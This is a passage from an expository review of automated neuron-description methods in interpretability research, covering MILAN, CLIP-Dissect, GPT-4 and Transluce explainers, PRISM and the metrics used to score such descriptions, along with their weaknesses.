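To estimate the two probabilities, they trained models on 60,000 descriptions that paid participants had written for about 20,000 units in seven vision networks. They then compared MILAN's descriptions with people's for neurons in networks it had not been trained on. On a measure of textual similarity, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25, and compositional explanations no more than 0.03. The comparison favours MILAN because it had learned how people phrase such descriptions, whereas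 a compositional explanation with several ORs won't resemble a person's sentence even if it is correct.

An experiment on removing neurons is better evidence that the descriptions are useful. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on images, half of which had the name of the correct class written in a corner. On test images with a random class name in the corner, its accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Removing just 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, while a similar procedure that ignored the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the test images to choose the 13, and when they chose without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

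MILAN did badly on concepts that were rare or absent in its training descriptions. It described one neuron as detecting "noodle dishes" when a person had written "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it left out the cupcakes. It also uses only a neuron's strongest activations and cannot test its descriptions on new images, whereas the later vision agent MAIA can.

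### Using an image-text model as the labeller

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs no new human labels because it uses CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP converts an image and a text into vectors whose dot product is large when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect first scores every image in an unlabelled collection against every entry in a list, normally the 20,000 most common English words. It then records a neuron's average activation on each image and picks the word whose scores best match those activations.

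The accuracy of the labels depends heavily on how "best match" is defined. Oikarinen and Weng tested several definitions on a classifier's output neurons, for which the correct label is the name of the class. With cosine similarity, which compares the two lists of numbers over all images, the label was correct only 10% of the time on average. With a measure that uses the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly, and discounts words that would fit many neurons, it was correct 77% of the time. This rose to 95% with the most suitable images.

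Hidden neurons are harder to evaluate because they have no official label and may not correspond to any word. Oikarinen and Weng rated the labels for 500 randomly chosen neurons and considered 65.5% of them a good match. CLIP-Dissect also gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons using a collection of images that contained no dogs. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept with no marked pixels always has an IoU of zero.

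Oikarinen and Weng also timed the four methods on five layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier:

| Method | What people supply | Form of the label | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with marked concepts | One concept | Over 4 hours |
| Compositional explanations | Images with marked concepts | Logical formula | Well over 14 hours |
| MILAN | Descriptions of neurons in other networks | Free text | 55 minutes 30 seconds |
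| CLIP-Dissect | Unlabelled images and a word list | One entry from the list | 3 minutes 50 seconds |

CLIP-Dissect is fast partly because it averages each activation map into one number. This discards the location of the activity, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify. The method also shares CLIP's weaknesses, for example on specialised material such as astronomical images, and it still can't describe a neuron that does different things at different activation levels. But it works on more than one kind of network. Compositional explanations work mainly on convolutional neurons, as *CoSy* (2024) points out, while Oikarinen and Weng also applied CLIP-Dissect to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

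### Are larger models easier to read?

There were reasons to hope that vision models would become easier to interpret as they grew. A network with more neurons can represent more concepts without combining several in one neuron, and models trained on more data make decisions more like people's. Bau and colleagues had also found detectors for more concepts in deeper networks. However, they counted matches with a fixed list of concepts, which does not show whether a person can understand a typical neuron.

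Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million parameters and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. For each of 767 units, participants saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. About 30 people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, and 76,000 of them passed all its quality checks.

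People chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the oldest design, and the newest were slightly harder. For every model, synthetic images from feature visualisation helped people less than photographs did.

The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme pairs, starting with images at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. The example images stayed the same, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People could recognise what activated a unit most strongly but could not predict much of its ordinary behaviour.

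### Replacing the judges

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would have cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, instead gave the task to a program that uses DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. For each of the two new images, the program calculates the average similarity to the strongly activating examples minus the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. The larger the gap between the two results, the higher the estimated probability of a correct choice. The unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 pairs.

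The researchers checked the score against people in two ways. On the 2023 data, it had a correlation of 0.98 with human accuracy across models and 0.80 across individual units. Each unit had a limited number of human answers, so even a perfect predictor would have reached only about 0.82 across units. The researchers had used 5% of those units to set the score's one adjustable parameter, but this could not have produced the ranking. They then predicted results for untested units, choosing the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in GoogLeNet and in ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 participants, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones. The correlation was 0.85, which makes the program a good substitute for people on this task.

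It allowed the researchers to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet highest. The averages differed mostly because some models had more nearly unreadable units, while the best units were similar in every model. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5). The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained a ResNet-50. Its score rose steeply in the first pass through the data and then declined as accuracy improved, perhaps because complicated detectors replaced simple ones for things like colour.

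A high score does not mean that a unit represents a useful concept, though. The ResNet-50 scored above chance before any training, apparently because its random units were sensitive to colour, and images of the same colour are easy to match.

### What later work changed

A control experiment has since cast doubt on some of the comparisons between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 task for two models but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have had to guess, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, because they could rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

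In the original results, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its new baseline and ViT-B/32 is 26 to 27 points above its own, so the order reverses. Subtracting a baseline is a crude correction, but a three-point lead isn't enough to rank the models when their baselines differ by six. The automated score probably has the same weakness, since it also uses the weakly activating examples and closely matches the human results. Nobody has measured baselines for the other 833 models.

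Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task without a wrong image to eliminate. Participants studied examples, then clicked where they expected activity in a new image. The task tested features learned by sparse autoencoders, so the results don't directly correct the earlier neuron scores. On a scale where 50 is chance, a vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, trained on captions or on images alone, scored between 71 and 80. People were most confident when describing the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score.

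The study found no significant relationship between these scores and ImageNet accuracy, and concluded that capability does not predict interpretability. But it covered only six models, and its estimated correlation of −0.48 is close to what the 2024 study found across 835 models. Evidence from other measures is mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports lower interpretability for vision transformers, but also for smaller and less accurate convolutional networks, which a simple trade-off with accuracy would predict to be more interpretable.

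## Having a language model describe a neuron

MILAN had to learn from descriptions people wrote. By 2023, a general-purpose language model needed no special training to read a set of texts and describe what they had in common. Cammarata, who had studied the curve detectors by hand, suggested using GPT-4 to explain neurons, and a simple trial worked. Steven Bills, Cammarata and eight colleagues at OpenAI developed the idea into a complete procedure and ran it on every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Many later methods for describing the units of language models build on this procedure.

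### Predicting activations from a description

To tell good descriptions from bad ones without official labels, OpenAI tested whether a language model that had only the description, called the simulator, could predict the neuron's activations. GPT-4 served as both explainer and simulator. The procedure for one neuron is as follows:

1. Software runs the subject model on tens of thousands of text excerpts and picks out those with the strongest activations.
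2. The explainer model receives these excerpts as a list of tokens, each followed by its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description.
3. The simulator receives the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts an activation for every token.
4. Software calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

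The simulator's prediction is the average of the possible numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If it gives a 60% probability to the number 9, 30% to 8 and 10% to 10, the predicted activation is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.8.

The score for real activations a and simulated activations s is the ordinary correlation coefficient, where ā and s̄ are the averages:

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²)

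Imagine a neuron with two unrelated jobs, responding to days of the week and to bodies of water. The table shows its activations on a six-word sentence and the predictions from two descriptions:

| | We | met | Monday | by | the | lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted from "days of the week and bodies of water" | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

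For the full description, both averages are 2.5, the numerator is 64.5 and the two sums of squares are 63.5 and 69.5, so the score is 64.5 / √(63.5 × 69.5) = 0.97. The description that omits bodies of water still scores 0.76. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance that the predictions can account for, so this description accounts for 57% of the variance even though it misses half of what the neuron does. If the test sentence had not mentioned a lake, the omission would not have lowered the score. The score also does not depend on scale, so halving every prediction would leave it unchanged.

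The choice of test excerpts greatly affects the score. Most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any strong activations to predict. The most activating excerpts contain plenty, but testing only on them doesn't penalise a description that is too broad, such as "numbers" for a neuron that responds only to years. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random excerpts. The research group EleutherAI considers even random excerpts a weak test of whether a description is too broad.

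OpenAI had a stricter test as well, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as its gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations / change with average activation)

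If the simulated activations change the probabilities by 0.002 on average and the constant changes them by 0.010, the score is 0.8. A description that does no better than the constant scores zero. This test requires extra runs of the subject model for every neuron, so OpenAI mostly relied on the correlation, which it found a reasonable substitute.

A description could also score well because its wording happened to help the simulator in a way that a person would not recognise. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to judge descriptions, and the judges preferred the ones with higher scores. But the concern applies to any score that depends on a second model. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, call such scoring the most widespread kind of automatic evaluation and point out that a high score may partly reflect the simulator's skill at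 finding patterns.

### The results for GPT-2 XL

Most of the descriptions were poor. Choi and colleagues report an average score of 0.151. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had descriptions that captured more than half of the variance, which requires a correlation of about 0.7. Just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI considered most of these neurons "not very interesting". It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to explain.

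A low score can mean that the explainer missed a simple pattern, that the simulator misapplied a good description, or that no short description exists. OpenAI varied the size of each model to see what was limiting the results. Larger explainers wrote better descriptions, but scores rose slowly, and even GPT-4's descriptions were worse than people's. Larger simulators also did better but did not match people.

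However, scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger, possibly because later layers are harder to explain. Scores also fell with depth within GPT-2 XL. The drop in larger models was a problem for OpenAI, which planned to interpret its largest models eventually and to rely on better explainers to keep up with them. The experiments cannot show whether these neurons are harder to describe or whether GPT-4 in particular described them badly.

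OpenAI also searched for directions, or mixtures of a layer's neurons, that could be described better than single neurons. It started with a random direction and obtained a description of it and predictions of its activations. Holding the predictions fixed, it adjusted the direction so that its actual activations correlated better with them, then had the new direction described and repeated the process. In one layer, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons. GPT-4 could therefore describe some units in this layer well, so weak explainers and simulators cannot be the only reason the neurons scored so badly. However, high scores are unsurprising because the procedure optimised the score itself, and they don't show that GPT-2 XL uses these directions for anything.

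### An explainer trained for the job

Choi and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce kept the basic procedure but improved almost every part of it. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL. They collected strongly activating excerpts from a million chat conversations and from web pages totalling 10 billion tokens, with separate sets for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations.

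A simple change to the format of the examples raised the scores. OpenAI had put a number after every token, which breaks up the text. Choi and colleagues instead put brackets around the strongly activating tokens and otherwise left the text intact. Asking the explainer to reason step by step before answering lowered the scores, perhaps because its descriptions became less varied.

Variety was important because the system writes many descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one with the highest simulation score. For a neuron in the last layer, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced these five:

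| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Tokens with certain capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" | 0.86 |
| Terms from technical information or official documents | 0.01 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |

The excerpts for this neuron included a legal notice in capitals and sentences in Russian and Italian, so they had no topic in common. The successful description is about spelling. A system that wrote only one description would probably have missed it, since the other four of the five were nearly useless or only partly right.

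Scoring that many candidates with a large simulator would have taken too much compute. Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on real activations to predict them directly from a description. They used it to choose the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, in both the positive and the negative direction. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to write the chosen description when shown the excerpts. With 50 attempts, the trained explainer scored as well as the original would have with about 150. For the final database, it wrote 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron, about 23 million in total.

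To compare these descriptions with a person's, the researchers tested four experts and chose the one with the best scores, who had also co-written the study. The expert described 100 neurons from the same excerpts, could check each attempt with the simulator, and wrote about three versions per neuron. On new excerpts, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's averaged 0.55. The automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

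The comparison is not entirely fair to the expert, because the simulator had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer. The researchers therefore repeated it with a larger Llama model that had no such training and only received instructions. The scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's, and the automatic descriptions scored higher for 65 neurons. The remaining advantage was small, and the system had 25 attempts where the expert had three. Still, the result shows that an automatic system can match a careful person at summarising the texts that activate a neuron most.

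The average of 0.61 should not be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.151, because the subject model, the texts and the simulator all changed. The simulator alone can make a large difference, as the lower scores from the untrained simulator show. GPT-2 XL's scores declined with depth, but Llama-3.1-8B's fall from the second layer to the twelfth and then rise again, so later layers are not always harder to describe.

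Describing every neuron cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for running the simulator, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. Each neuron has two descriptions, so each description cost about 2.3 cents. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each description, and at that rate one person would need more than 27 working years to write them all.

These inexpensive descriptions cover only part of what a neuron does. Choi and colleagues scored them mostly on the strongest activations, but found that neurons with high attributions for an output were sometimes active only at lower levels, which the descriptions may not cover. Some neurons described in the database as responding to the Bible were active on unrelated text. The researchers concluded that applications such as steering need descriptions precise enough to predict when a neuron will be inactive in related contexts.

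### Describing what a neuron does to the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) proposed two ways to describe a neuron's effect without relying on the texts that activate it. Both produce a list of tokens, which an explainer model then summarises.

VocabProj uses only the model's weights. It takes the vector v that a neuron adds to the residual stream and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, just as the model does with the final residual stream:

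w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

Here W_U is the matrix that turns the stream into logits, and LayerNorm is the normalisation that precedes it. The explainer receives the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. The scores leave out anything later layers do with the vector, but TokenChange includes those effects. It runs the model on 32 short passages, runs it again with the neuron's activation fixed at a high value, and lists the tokens whose logits changed most on average.

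The blog post *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* gives an example from Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. One learned feature is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral", which suggests a description like "events". It promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year". The feature therefore seems to help the model complete phrases such as "election year", which neither list would show alone.

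Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the input and output descriptions of 100 learned features whose descriptions had passed tests of both input and output. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, in another 23% the output description was a more general version of the input description, and in 13% the two had no clear relation.

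In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. A description passes if the first group produces the higher average activation. In the output test, the subject model writes text with the unit's activation fixed at several unusual levels, then does the same for two randomly chosen units. A judge model reads the description and picks which of the three sets of texts matches it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

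These are the percentages of descriptions that passed for 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Basis of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating texts | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Strongly activating texts, using Choi and colleagues' descriptions | 89.8 | 39.0 |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Texts, VocabProj and TokenChange descriptions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 |

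The descriptions based on activating texts did little better than guessing on the output test, even those by Choi and colleagues, which were the best in the table on the input test. Someone who used these descriptions to choose which neurons to steer would often be surprised by the result. The output-based descriptions did better but still failed more than half the time. Part of the difficulty may be that a single neuron changes the residual stream only slightly.

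Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining the methods gives the best results overall. That holds for many of the learned features they tested, but not quite for these neurons, where a specialised description has the highest score in each column. The joined description scores about five points below the best description on the input test and is statistically tied with VocabProj on the output test. The input test is also lenient, since a description passes however small the difference between the two groups of sentences.

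Output-based methods don't require searching a large dataset for activating texts. For all the MLP units in Gemma-2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that searching even a small sample takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange. But these estimates appear to cover only the subject model. An explainer still has to write each description, and this accounted for three quarters of Choi and colleagues' spending, which did not include the search. The saving on a full set of descriptions could therefore be much smaller than these ratios suggest.

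The output descriptions also have gaps. They depend on the model's vocabulary, so they suit a neuron that promotes the names of months better than one that tracks position in a sentence. The researchers also did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it. A gated neuron can do either, depending on the input, because a negative activation lowers the scores of the tokens at the top of its VocabProj list.

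### Several descriptions for one neuron

These methods normally give a neuron one description for each direction of its activation. If the neuron responds to unrelated things, the explainer must pick one of them or find a phrase vague enough to cover them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced a method that first groups the activating texts, then describes each group separately.

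The PRISM method collects 1,000 web excerpts whose average activations are in the top 1% for a neuron, spaced evenly through that range. A second model converts each excerpt into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm divides the vectors into five groups. For each group, an explainer model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, receives the 20 excerpts that activate the neuron most, with the important tokens in brackets, and describes what they share.

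OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning. PRISM described it as responding to several things, including quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. PRISM always uses five groups, so even a neuron with a single meaning gets five descriptions, but these should resemble one another. For a neuron that responds to units of time, nearly all five mentioned time. The average similarity between a neuron's descriptions therefore gives a rough measure of how polysemantic it is.

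To test a description, the researchers had Gemini write ten texts that fit it and compared the neuron's average activation on these with its average activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The resulting score, the AUC, is the share of all 10,000 pairs in which the matching text activates the neuron more. Random descriptions should score about 0.5. The researchers tested 60 neurons in each of two models and compared PRISM with earlier descriptions, using OpenAI's for GPT-2 XL and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' combined input and output descriptions for Llama:

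| Subject model | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Earlier single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

Picking the best of five descriptions gives PRISM an advantage over a single attempt, and PRISM seems far ahead on this measure, which the researchers emphasise. In a control experiment on GPT-2 XL, they replaced each neuron's descriptions with five taken from other neurons. The best of these still scored 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's descriptions of the correct neurons. PRISM's best descriptions scored 0.85, well above the control, so they contain real information about the neuron. However, its typical description was no better than OpenAI's, and on Llama it was close to chance.

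That is a weakness because PRISM is meant to list everything a neuron does, so all five descriptions should be accurate. Its descriptions of each Llama neuron were also nearly as different from one another as descriptions chosen at random. Llama's neurons could be extremely polysemantic, but the scores are so close to chance that many of the descriptions may be wrong. PRISM also ignores the negative activations of Llama's gated neurons.

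The test may also favour PRISM over OpenAI's method, because PRISM selects texts by a neuron's average activation over a long excerpt and the test measures the same average. OpenAI's explainer received short excerpts with an activation for each token, so its descriptions may identify a word that causes a brief, strong response but barely affects the average. With only 60 neurons per model, small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better.

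PRISM is slower than Choi and colleagues' system. It takes about nine minutes to produce the five descriptions for each neuron on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At the hourly rate implied by Choi and colleagues' simulator bill, that would cost about 27 cents per neuron, excluding any charges for Gemini. Doing this separately for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take one A100 almost eight years, though sharing the dataset search between neurons should reduce the time.

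*NeuronScope* (2026) proposes a multi-agent system for describing polysemantic neurons. It criticises earlier methods for writing a description once, or choosing the best of several, without using the neuron's real activations to revise it. OpenAI had tried a simple version of such revision in 2023. GPT-4 suggested possible counterexamples to a description, then revised the description after seeing the neuron's activations on them. These revisions raised the descriptions' scores.

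## Testing whether a description is right

A description predicts which texts will activate a unit, or what the unit will do to the output, so software can test it on texts that weren't used to write it. OpenAI's simulation score does this token by token, but it takes so much computation that researchers usually test only a few excerpts per unit. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues at EleutherAI, 2025) introduced five other ways to score descriptions, two of which, detection and fuzzing, are now widely used. Other researchers have since tested both the descriptions and the scores, often with discouraging results.

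### The EleutherAI pipeline

Paulo and colleagues built their software mainly for the features that sparse autoencoders learn, which can number in the millions. They ran two subject models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 10 million tokens of text and recorded when each feature was active. For each feature, an explainer model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads 40 passages of 32 tokens and writes a short description. The passages have markers around the active tokens, with the activations of those tokens listed below.

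The passages shown to the explainer affect how accurate its description is. Given only the most activating passages, the explainer described one feature as the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the whole range of activations, it also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy on the detection test rose from 74% to 93%. But a wider sample can also hide the pattern. For another feature, the top passages led to a description about food, especially leftovers, which scored 89%, while the wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 54%. On average, descriptions based on wider samples scored slightly higher.

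Four of the five scores measure how well a description separates passages that activate the feature from passages that don't:

- **Detection:** The judge, a language model, reads the description and five unmarked passages, and decides which passages contain what the description mentions.
- **Fuzzing:** The passages have some tokens marked, and the judge decides whether every marked token fits the description. If the description is "American football positions", a passage about line coaches with "about" and "men" marked should get a no.
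- **Surprisal:** A language model calculates how probable each passage is after the description, and again after the phrase "Various unrelated sentences". A good description should raise the probability of active passages more than that of inactive ones.
- **Embedding:** A small model converts the description and the passages into vectors. The active passages should be more similar to the description.

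The fifth, intervention scoring, tests a description of the feature's effect on the output.

Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. The table gives the cost of testing 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for every method except embedding. It also shows how closely each score's ranking of features matched the rankings from simulation and from people, who rated the descriptions of 81 features on a four-point scale.

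| Score | Cost | Rank correlation with simulation | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | not reported | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 1 | 0.60 |

The lower figure for simulation applies to a method that predicts all the activations at once. This method needs probabilities that the providers of the best closed models don't supply. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing the descriptions costs $200 per million features, and even the cheap tests cost far more than that.

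The scores disagree partly because they measure different things. The description "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing, because a judge can easily tell a marked link from other marked text, but only 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting which parts of the link activate the feature. Another description, of verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but not the contexts in which that word activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one score.

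For the larger of two SAEs on Gemma, the median description scored 76% on fuzzing and 74% on detection. Randomly assigned descriptions scored 51% on both, about the same as guessing. Descriptions written by a person or by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a more expensive model, scored no better than Llama's.

### Scoring a description by its effect

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma that makes the model produce words about reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the feature's detection score was only 0.6. The feature is active where such words are likely to come next, and the passages leading up to them have no simple property in common. To describe those passages accurately, an explainer would need to work out much of what the subject model computes before the feature.

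For intervention scoring, the explainer works much as in TokenChange, describing the next tokens that become more likely when the feature is artificially strengthened. The subject model then continues 30 other passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. A judge model reads each continuation and calculates the probability of the description. The score is the average of

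log p(description | changed text) − log p(description | normal text)

If the judge gives "reputation" a probability of 0.001 after the normal text and 0.004 after the changed text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A very strong intervention can make a model repeat a single word, which is trivial to describe. The researchers therefore adjusted each intervention until it changed the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount and compared only interventions of equal strength.

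At layer 32 of Gemma, descriptions of real features had higher intervention scores than shuffled descriptions or descriptions of random features. In early layers, intervention scores were low throughout. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have a describable effect. But the relationship was weak, and the two scores judged different descriptions, so a good intervention score doesn't make a failed description of the inputs more accurate.

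Few researchers test a neuron's effects. Feldhus and Kopf's table of evaluation methods lists eleven studies that use simulation and three that intervene on the model.

### When a unit is rarely active

Detection tests often use equal numbers of active and inactive passages. Paulo and colleagues used 100 of each to compare ways of writing descriptions, and *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses ten of each. In ordinary text, most units are active far less than half the time, so a description that does well on a balanced test can be nearly useless for finding real activations.

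Suppose a neuron is active on one passage in 1,000. Using its description, a judge flags 95% of the active passages (the sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the inactive ones unflagged (the specificity). On a balanced test, its accuracy is 95%. On 100,000 ordinary passages, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Neuron inactive | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |

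Of the 5,090 flagged passages, only 95 activate the neuron, so the precision is about 2%. Raising it to 50% at the same sensitivity would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

A test with 100 inactive passages cannot establish that. A judge with 99% specificity would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes on 100 inactive passages, yet its precision on ordinary text would be only 9%. A much larger sample would help, but with 10,000 ordinary passages per unit, about ten of them active, detection would cost about 59 cents per unit, 100 times as much as in the table of costs above.

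Randomly chosen inactive passages also make the test too easy, because they seldom contain a near miss. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave out the condition, and the description will still get a perfect score. The study checked its own descriptions against regular expressions (exact search patterns for text). About half were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. One remedy, used in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), is to include passages on which the feature is inactive but a similar one is active.

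### Errors in GPT-4's best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of OpenAI's best descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, each with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

To find false positives, the researchers had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each into a sentence. They checked whether the neuron was active on it. To find false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and removed the faulty ones.

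The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the words that fit a description did not activate the neuron. The average recall, or sensitivity, was 0.50, so half the words that activated the neuron did not fit the description. The F1 score, which combines the two and is low if either is low, averaged 0.56. Descriptions randomly paired with neurons scored zero. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

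The test was harsh in counting any activation above zero, because OpenAI had mostly tried to describe strong ones. Weak responses to unrelated words therefore lowered the recall. The low threshold cannot explain the false positives, though, because it should have made it easy for a word that fit the description to count as active.

Huang and colleagues explain how descriptions with these errors could still get high simulation scores. OpenAI used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five random. If a neuron responds only to "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", the error can only show up in an excerpt that contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the five random excerpts have about a 0.5% chance of including one. A larger random sample gives a harder test. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found significantly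 lower scores when it used only random excerpts.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the model's output. They chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from a prompt about a different country. If these neurons represent the location, the model should name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions did no better than randomly chosen neurons. Neurons chosen by descriptions about numbers did better than random ones, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations on the relevant words.

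The researchers found no task in which replacing one neuron's activation had the expected effect, and suspected that single neurons are the wrong unit to study. Arora and colleagues later found a counterexample, a state-capital neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but its description also gave little hint of its role.

Some descriptions are also too vague to test properly. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". It isn't clear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, or whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. People could settle this by asking the writer. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language. A program would be easier to check, but many patterns that explainers describe, such as a passage's topic, are hard to write as a short program.

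### Which metrics notice a bad description

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested metrics for scoring descriptions of neurons. They began with labels that correctly marked which inputs contain a neuron's concept. In one test, they randomly removed half of the positive labels to imitate a description that is too specific, such as "black cats" for a neuron that responds to all cats. In the other, they added random positive labels until there were twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad, such as "animals". A sound metric should give the altered labels a lower score in both tests. To pass, its score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons, both in real vision and language models and in idealised simulations.

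Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU (the overlap measure in Network Dissection) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Plain accuracy failed both tests. Balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and AUC missed many descriptions that were too broad. Detection and fuzzing results are usually reported using one of these failing metrics.

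The main cause is again that units are rarely active. If we broaden a perfect description of a neuron that is active on one passage in 1,000 so that it also covers an equal number of inactive passages, its precision falls from 100% to 50%. But its specificity only falls from 100% to 99.9%, so balanced accuracy drops by 0.0005, which is too little for that metric to pass the test.

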